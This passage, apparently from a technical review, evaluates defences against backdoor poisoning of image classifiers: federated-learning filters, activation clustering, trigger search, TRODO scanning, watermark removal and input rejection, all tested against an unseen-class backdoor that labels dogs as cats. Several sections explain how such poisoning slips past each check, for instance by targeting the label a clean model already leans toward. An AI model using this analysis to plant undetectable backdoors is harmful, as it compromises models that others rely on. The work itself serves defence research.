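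4. It trains only those kernels, which make up about 15% of the model's parameters, on both sets. It then restores the original running statistics and sends the model to the clients.
5. It limits the size of the returned updates and averages them all.

The following results come from CIFAR-10 attacks that lasted 600 rounds, with one malicious client in each. Each range covers three attack methods and gives the average attack accuracy over the last 20 rounds.

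| Backdoor | Norm clipping only | BackdoorIndicator | TrojanDam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended noise trigger | 78.7–79.5% | 40.8–46.6% | 9.8–22.6% |
| Cars with striped walls | 63.3–65.3% | 44.3–52.1% | 14.9–17.9% |
| Edge-case images | 51.7–70.4% | 10.6–18.7% | 10.4–20.7% |

TrojanDam did much better than BackdoorIndicator on the first two backdoors and about equally well on edge cases. It was weaker against attackers who optimise the trigger, whose attacks reached 30.8% and 36.0% accuracy after only 100 rounds. None of these tests used an unseen class.

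The flood data must contain varied pictures. In one test, attack accuracy was 79% without the defence. It fell to about 23% when the flood data were CIFAR-100 photographs, but only to 65–72% with handwritten characters and 56–63% with random noise.

Using more flood images delays the backdoor but lowers the model's ordinary accuracy. With 200 images, attack accuracy reached 35% at round 588, and ordinary accuracy was 89.0%. With 800, a determined attacker still reached 35%, but not until round 2,104, and ordinary accuracy was 86.7%. Without an attack, ordinary accuracy under TrojanDam was 90.2%.

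Dai and colleagues tested attackers who know how TrojanDam works. Attackers who avoided the protected kernels reached 19.7%, because they had to use parts of the network that honest clients often change. Attackers who sent very large updates reached 18.9% with the limit on update size (clipping) and 52.5% without it, so clipping provides much of the protection against them.

TrojanDam may protect the wrong part of the network when the backdoor labels dogs as cats, because the backdoor can build on features that recognise real cats, and honest clients already train those features in every round. TrojanDam's random labels might also change how an unattacked model classifies dogs, so the natural rate of dogs classified as cats has to be measured in a control run with TrojanDam switched on.

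### Keeping the server's images separate from the attacker's

Li and Dai require that the server's images share no classes with the main task. When testing these defences on an unseen class, the evaluator should also make sure that the server's images don't include that class. If the attacker uses handwritten digits and the server trains on handwritten characters, the server has trained on almost the same images as the attacker, an advantage that a real server would have only by luck.

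The overlap is easier to miss for dogs, because CIFAR-100 has no dog class but does have wolves and foxes. An evaluator could run the test with and without those classes in the server's data. A large difference in the results would mean that the defence works mainly when the server happens to have pictures that resemble the attacker's.

| Defence | What it needs | What its developers tested | What remains untested |
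|---|---|---|---|
| BNGuard | Batch-normalisation statistics from each client; an honest majority in every round | Digits, clothing and house numbers as unseen classes, with disguised updates | A removed sibling class; attackers who know the defence; its cost when nobody attacks |
| BackdoorIndicator | Each client's model; unfamiliar images fairly close to the main task | Pixel and noise triggers, striped-wall cars, edge cases | Near and far unseen classes |
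| Coward | Each client's model; unfamiliar images; a watermark pattern | Visible and faint triggers, natural features, attackers who guess the watermark | Near and far unseen classes; an attack on the watermark's own label |
| TrojanDam | Varied unfamiliar images; extra training each round; a limit on the size of each update | Several kinds of trigger, striped-wall cars, edge cases, attackers who know the defence | Near and far unseen classes; its effect on the natural rate |

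## Checking the finished model and its inputs

An owner who keeps all the training data in one place can inspect the images, which a federated server cannot do. An owner who has only the finished model can test it for backdoors, try to remove them, or reject unfamiliar inputs while the model is in use. Researchers designed most of these methods for backdoors that use triggers, so a tester often has to work out how a method would handle an unseen class.

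### Looking at the training data

Anyone who looks through the images labelled "cat" will notice a dog among them. The inspector doesn't need to know whether an attacker or a careless annotator mislabelled it, because they should remove the image either way.

A random sample is often enough. If a share $q$ of the images under one label is poisoned, the chance that a sample of $m$ images contains at least one of them is

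$$1 - (1-q)^m$$

If an attacker adds 500 dog images to 5,000 real cat images, a random sample of 32 has a 95% chance of including a dog. If the attacker adds only 50, the sample needs to be about 300 images for the same chance. Checking ten labels this way takes between 320 and 3,000 images in total, which one person can look through in a day.

Inspection is harder when the inspector cannot recognise the unseen class. For example, a scan that shows an unlisted disease may look normal to anyone but a specialist. Inspection is also harder when there are many labels, because a collection with thousands of labels requires inspecting thousands of samples.

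### Activation clustering

Software can narrow the search. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, describe a method that needs no trusted data:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poisoned examples.
2. Run every training image through the network and record the outputs of its last hidden layer, called activations.
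3. For each label, compress the activations to ten numbers per image and divide the images into two clusters with k-means.
4. Decide whether one of the two clusters is poisoned.

When 10% of the handwritten digits under each label carried a trigger, the clusters separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. The method made no errors on stop signs with stickers that were labelled "speed limit", or on film reviews with a signature added as the trigger.

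Chen and colleagues explain that the network labels both stickered stop signs and real speed limit signs as "speed limit", but for different reasons. It still has to recognise ordinary stop signs, so a stickered one produces activations close to theirs.

This explanation does not apply to dogs labelled as cats, because none of the correctly labelled images require the network to tell dogs from cats. In one digit experiment, Chen and colleagues merged sevens, eights and nines under a single label and poisoned that label with fours, fives and sixes. The poisoned digits still formed their own cluster, but the sevens, eights and nines were much less clearly separated from one another. The researchers suspect this happened because the network never had to learn the difference. Dogs and cats that share a label are in the same position, so k-means might divide the images by pose or background instead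 of by animal. Digits labelled "bird" would probably form a separate cluster, since they look unlike birds. Chen and colleagues tested neither case.

Even if the dogs form their own cluster, the owner still has to identify it as poisoned, because k-means always produces two clusters, even from clean data. Chen and colleagues got their best automatic results from "exclusionary reclassification". The owner trains a new model without the suspicious cluster and uses it to classify the images in that cluster. The score is $l/p$, where $l$ is the number of images that receive their training label and $p$ is the number that receive the most common other label. A score below 1 marks the cluster as poisoned. In the tests, poisoned clusters scored at most 0.13, because the new model tended to assign the images to their true class, and clean clusters scored at least 3.54.

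For an unseen class, the new model is also the unattacked control, so natural rates predict the score. The table uses the rates reported earlier for CIFAR-10, on the assumption that the cluster contains only the mislabelled images.

| Images and their false label | Given that label by the new model | Given the most common other label | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs, "cat" | About 66% | At most 34% | At least 1.9 | Clean |
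| Trucks, "automobile" | 69.3% | 13.5% | 5.1 | Clean |
| Trucks, "airplane" | 13.5% | 69.3% | 0.19 | Poisoned |
| Digits, the attacker's label | 5.9% | At least 10.5% | At most 0.56 | Poisoned |

By this calculation, the check would pass exactly those attacks whose target label is the one a clean model already tends to assign. It would catch trucks labelled "airplane" but wrongly identify them as automobiles.

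The owner can avoid this problem by looking at the clusters. Chen and colleagues suggest shrinking the images in each cluster and arranging them in a mosaic. If the clustering had separated the dogs from the cats, a mosaic of dogs under the label "cat" would be obvious.

The two kinds of backdoor also need different repairs. Chen and colleagues gave the poisoned digits their correct labels and continued training, which took 14 passes through the repaired examples, compared with 80 passes through the full data to retrain from scratch. A model without a "dog" class has no correct label for dog images, so its owner has to delete them and retrain, or add the class. Deleting them removes the backdoor, but the retrained model will still put dogs in the target class as often as a model never trained on them would.

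### Reconstructing a trigger

An owner without the training data can search the finished model for a trigger. Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *DeBackdoor*, consider a developer who can run a supplier's model but can't see its weights, and who has only a few clean images. The developer looks for a change $\Delta$ that sends as many clean images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ as possible to some label $t$:

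$$\max_{\Delta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i+\Delta)=t]$$

The search starts with a random patch or another change, such as a colour filter. At each step, it alters a pixel or moves or reshapes the patch, and usually keeps the new version if it works better. Early on, it often accepts worse versions too, to avoid getting stuck. A small improvement may not change any label, so the search uses a smoothed success rate that also responds to shifts in the model's scores. Popovic and colleagues report almost perfect detection across a wide range of triggers.

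Defenses that search for a trigger rely on the reasoning that attackers want a high success rate, so a backdoored model must have a trigger that achieves one. The dogs-to-cats backdoor needs no such trigger. The attacker shows the model an ordinary photograph of a dog, so $\Delta$ is zero, and adding zero to the developer's clean photographs of cats and ships changes nothing. The search may therefore correctly find no small trigger in a model that is still backdoored.

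Allowing larger changes would not help much. If the search could cover a ship with a whole dog, the model might classify the image as "cat", but a clean model probably would too.

A more suitable search would test classes instead of patterns. The tester could show a CIFAR-10 model ordinary photographs from each of the hundred CIFAR-100 classes and record how often it gives each label. The same test on an independently trained model would supply the natural rates. Some of the 1,000 pairs of rates will differ widely just because the models were trained separately, so the tester should repeat any striking result with new photographs and a second comparison model. The developer Popovic and colleagues describe cannot train a comparison model, and without one the tester could not tell a backdoor from a natural resemblance.

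### Scanning with unfamiliar images

In *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025) take an approach that seems closer to the problem. They argue that planting a backdoor creates "blind spots", where the model treats unfamiliar images as familiar. Their scanner, TRODO, tries to push unfamiliar images into these blind spots.

TRODO measures familiarity by the model's highest softmax probability. For each unfamiliar image $x$, it finds a small alteration that raises this score, giving a new image $x^*$. It then averages the rise over $n$ images:

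$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\max_j p_j(x_i^*) - \max_j p_j(x_i)\right]$$

TRODO uses a model known to be clean to set both the limit on the size of the alteration and the threshold for $S$. It flags any suspect model whose average rise exceeds the threshold.

Mirzaei and colleagues tested TRODO on image classifiers, half clean and half with one of eight kinds of backdoor. When the attacker used a single target label, TRODO classified 90.7% of the models correctly with some clean training images and 79.4% without any. Neural Cleanse, a well-known trigger reconstruction method, classified 55.0% correctly, and guessing would give 50%. On TrojAI, a harder public benchmark, TRODO's accuracy ranged from 86.2% in one of the early rounds to 61.3% in the latest.

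For CIFAR-10 models, accuracy depended on the choice of unfamiliar images. It was 96.8% with photographs from a similar collection, 82.6% with house numbers and 78.7% with pictures of clothing. Mirzaei and colleagues explain that similar images lie closer to the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar, so a small change can push them across it.

All eight backdoors had triggers. An unseen-class backdoor also teaches the model to treat unfamiliar images as familiar, so the method's general idea applies to it, but two of the method's details do not.

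One is the theory. Mirzaei and colleagues prove, for very simple networks, that a backdoor makes a model more sensitive to small alterations by an amount that grows at least in proportion to

$$\frac{m}{n}\,\lVert t\rVert,$$

where $m$ and $n$ are now the numbers of poisoned and clean training examples and $t$ is the trigger. With no trigger, this expression is zero and the theorem promises nothing. The proof also assumes that each poisoned input is an ordinary input plus $t$, so it does not cover dogs at all.

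The other is that TRODO measures a rise in the score, not the score itself. These invented values show how that could hide a backdoor:

| Model and test images | Score before | Score after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, unfamiliar images | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Backdoor with a trigger, unfamiliar images | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Unseen-class backdoor, images of the attacked class | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

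In the last row, the tester happened to choose the attacker's class. The model is already so confident that the score can hardly rise, and TRODO would rate it as especially clean. A tester should therefore also compare the starting scores with those of a clean model.

### What defence papers have tested

Abad and colleagues' November 2025 review of 183 defence papers defines a backdoor as behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In its formal description, the attacker always adds a trigger to some of the training data. An ordinary photograph of a dog therefore does not count as an attack, and readers cannot tell from the review how many of the defences would stop an attack that uses one.

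The papers also mostly used old attacks. The two most common, a patch and a blended image, both date from 2017, and none of the five most common is newer than 2021. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows the defence.

Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a collection of more than a million photographs in a thousand classes, while over 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10. An evaluator can remove a class from MNIST or CIFAR-10 in minutes, so the use of these simple datasets does not explain the lack of evidence on unseen classes. But it is risky to assume that a good result with them will hold on other datasets. When Abad and colleagues re-tested a selection of defences on ImageNet-1K, only Metasift, which works on the data before training, nearly eliminated the backdoors while keeping the models accurate. Metasift was not always reliable, and against one subtle trigger on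 CIFAR-100 it reduced ordinary accuracy to below 10%.

Nearly 60% of the defences work on a finished model, while under 5% work only before training or combine stages. This emphasis is unfortunate for unseen classes, because the false labels are much easier to see in the data than in the model's weights.

### Evidence from ownership watermarks

An owner who cannot retrain from clean data can only try to remove the backdoor from the finished model. Research on watermarks offers some evidence about whether this works. Since 2018, model owners have deliberately trained models to give false labels to certain unfamiliar images, so that they can identify a stolen copy by testing whether it gives the same labels. A thief wants to remove this watermark, and methods that succeed may also remove backdoors.

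In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) gave random labels to 100 abstract pictures and trained models on them together with the ordinary data. These models gave all 100 pictures their assigned labels. Models trained without the pictures did so for 7% of them on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. Accuracy on the ordinary data differed by less than half a percentage point.

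Further training on the original data left these watermarks largely intact. Adi and colleagues also retrained the models on a different set of photographs, then put the original output layer back to test the watermark. The CIFAR-10 model still assigned the planted labels to 72% of the watermark pictures, and the CIFAR-100 model to 62%. An ImageNet model retrained on CIFAR-10 did so for only 24%. Watermarks added after ordinary training were easier to remove than those present from the start.

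*Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2021) reports stronger attempts to remove eleven kinds of watermark. The table gives the share of watermark images that still received their planted labels for two of these kinds, the abstract pictures and "Unrelated", which uses images from outside the model's task.

| Treatment | Unrelated, CIFAR-10 | Unrelated, CIFAR-100 | Abstract, CIFAR-10 | Abstract, CIFAR-100 |
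|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning | 99.1% | 92.8% | 60% | 26% |
| Pruning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Copying | 95.3% | 0% | 24% | 2% |
| Fine-tuning with imitation watermark images | 17.3% | 0% | 54% | 23% |

Fine-tuning continues training the model, here on half of the test set and on outside images that the watermarked model had labelled. Pruning deletes the smallest weights in some layers. Copying trains a new network from random weights to reproduce the old model's labels. The CIFAR-100 copies lost so much ordinary accuracy that their low scores don't show that copying is a useful removal method.

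The last row is the most relevant to an owner who suspects a particular class. Lee and colleagues generated images that resembled the watermark images, gave them random other labels and added them to the fine-tuning data. This greatly weakened most of the Unrelated watermarks. On traffic signs, 99.8% of the planted labels survived at first. When the researchers left out the outside images that the watermarked model had labelled, this fell to 0% with no loss of ordinary accuracy. An owner who uses a suspect model to label new training data may likewise reteach the backdoor.

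An owner who suspects that dogs trigger the backdoor can use real photographs of dogs instead of imitations. But training the model on dogs with random labels could make it worse at recognising cats, since the two share many features. The aim should be to restore the rate at which a model without a backdoor labels dogs as cats. Pushing that rate down to 10% would train the model to avoid "cat" more than a model without a backdoor does.

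In *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019) report that copying removed watermarks completely, including those made of abstract pictures. They counted removal as complete when the copy gave the planted labels no more often than random guessing would. They trained their copies only on images from the model's normal task. Lee and colleagues also used outside images, so the old model could pass on some of its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. This may be why 95.3% of the Unrelated labels survived on CIFAR-10. A network that never had the watermark might also give some of the images the same labels, which could account for part of that figure.

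### Memorised pictures and whole classes

As Shafieinejad and colleagues point out, the owner tests the abstract watermark on the same pictures that the model trained on. Their labels are random, so the network has no general rule to learn and can only memorise each picture. An unseen-class backdoor that makes the model label dogs as cats, by contrast, has to work on pictures of dogs that were not in the training data.

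That difference could make a backdoor either easier or harder to remove. Memorised pictures depend on the network's spare capacity, which ordinary training may leave unchanged or gradually overwrite. Further training on cats would probably reinforce a dogs-to-cats backdoor, but an owner can easily collect new photographs of dogs to train against it. A thief trying to remove a backdoor that uses a hundred abstract pictures cannot guess which ones someone chose.

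The Unrelated watermark is probably the closer comparison. Lee and colleagues illustrate a forged watermark of this type with slightly altered apples that a CIFAR-10 model labels "airplane", almost the same setup as an unseen-class backdoor. If giving similar images the same label teaches the model a rule, that might explain why fine-tuning removed so little of the watermark. But the scores were measured only on the watermark images. A direct test would plant the false label on one set of apples, apply each removal method, and measure the lift on apples the model has never seen.

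### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

An owner can also leave the backdoor in place and have the system answer "unknown" whenever an input's familiarity score falls below a threshold $\theta$. The simplest score is again the highest softmax probability. For an attack with target label $t$, the measure that matters is then the share of unseen-class images that get the target label and also pass the threshold:

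$$A_\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i)=t \ \text{ and } \ \max_j p_j(x_i)\geq\theta\right]$$

Raising $\theta$ lowers this share but also makes the system reject more ordinary inputs. Suppose a threshold rejects 80% of dogs and 5% of images from known classes. If 10 of the next 10,000 images show dogs, the system will reject about 8 dog images and 500 ordinary ones. That may be acceptable if a person can review the rejected images, but probably not if a car has to brake for each one.

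Poisoning is likely to make the unseen class look more familiar. When an attacker trains on dogs labelled "cat", the loss for each image is $-\log p_{\text{cat}}$, so reducing the loss requires raising the probability of "cat". In the earlier example with three labels, a dog received scores of 2, 0 and −1, which gave "cat" a probability of 84%. If poisoning raised the cat score from 2 to 6, the probability would be 99.7%. A check that accepts only images whose highest probability is at least 95% would reject the dog before the attack and accept it afterwards.

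Mirzaei and colleagues added triggers to unfamiliar images, such as random noise, and found that backdoored models gave these images much higher familiarity scores than a clean model did. This suggests that training on false labels can raise a model's confidence even on images very different from the mislabeled ones, but they did not measure confidence on a poisoned unseen class.

A detector that does not rely on the classifier's confidence is harder to corrupt this way. Lee and colleagues tested one against watermark images. For each class, they used clean images from half of the test set to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The system passed each input to the autoencoder for the class the classifier predicted, and rejected the input if the rebuilt image differed too much from the original.

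For Unrelated images, the detector was right 97.9% of the time on traffic signs and 86.7% on CIFAR-100, but only 49.7% on CIFAR-10. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, because there were equal numbers of ordinary and watermark images. The poison probably does not explain the failure on CIFAR-10, because it affected only which autoencoder the system used. Nor does a shortage of training images, because each CIFAR-100 autoencoder had a tenth as many. A clean detector can still miss images from outside the task.

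To isolate the effect of poisoning, an evaluator can run the same dog photographs through the attacked model and an unattacked control, using the same detector and setting each model's threshold to reject 5% of ordinary images. Suppose the attacked model labels 90% of dogs as cats and the control labels 66%, a lift of 24 points. If 85% of dogs pass the threshold as cats in the attacked model but only 30% do in the control, the lift after rejection is 55 points. The backdoor would then do more damage in a system that rejects unfamiliar inputs than the raw labels suggest, because it would make the model more confident in wrong labels that the detector would otherwise have rejected.
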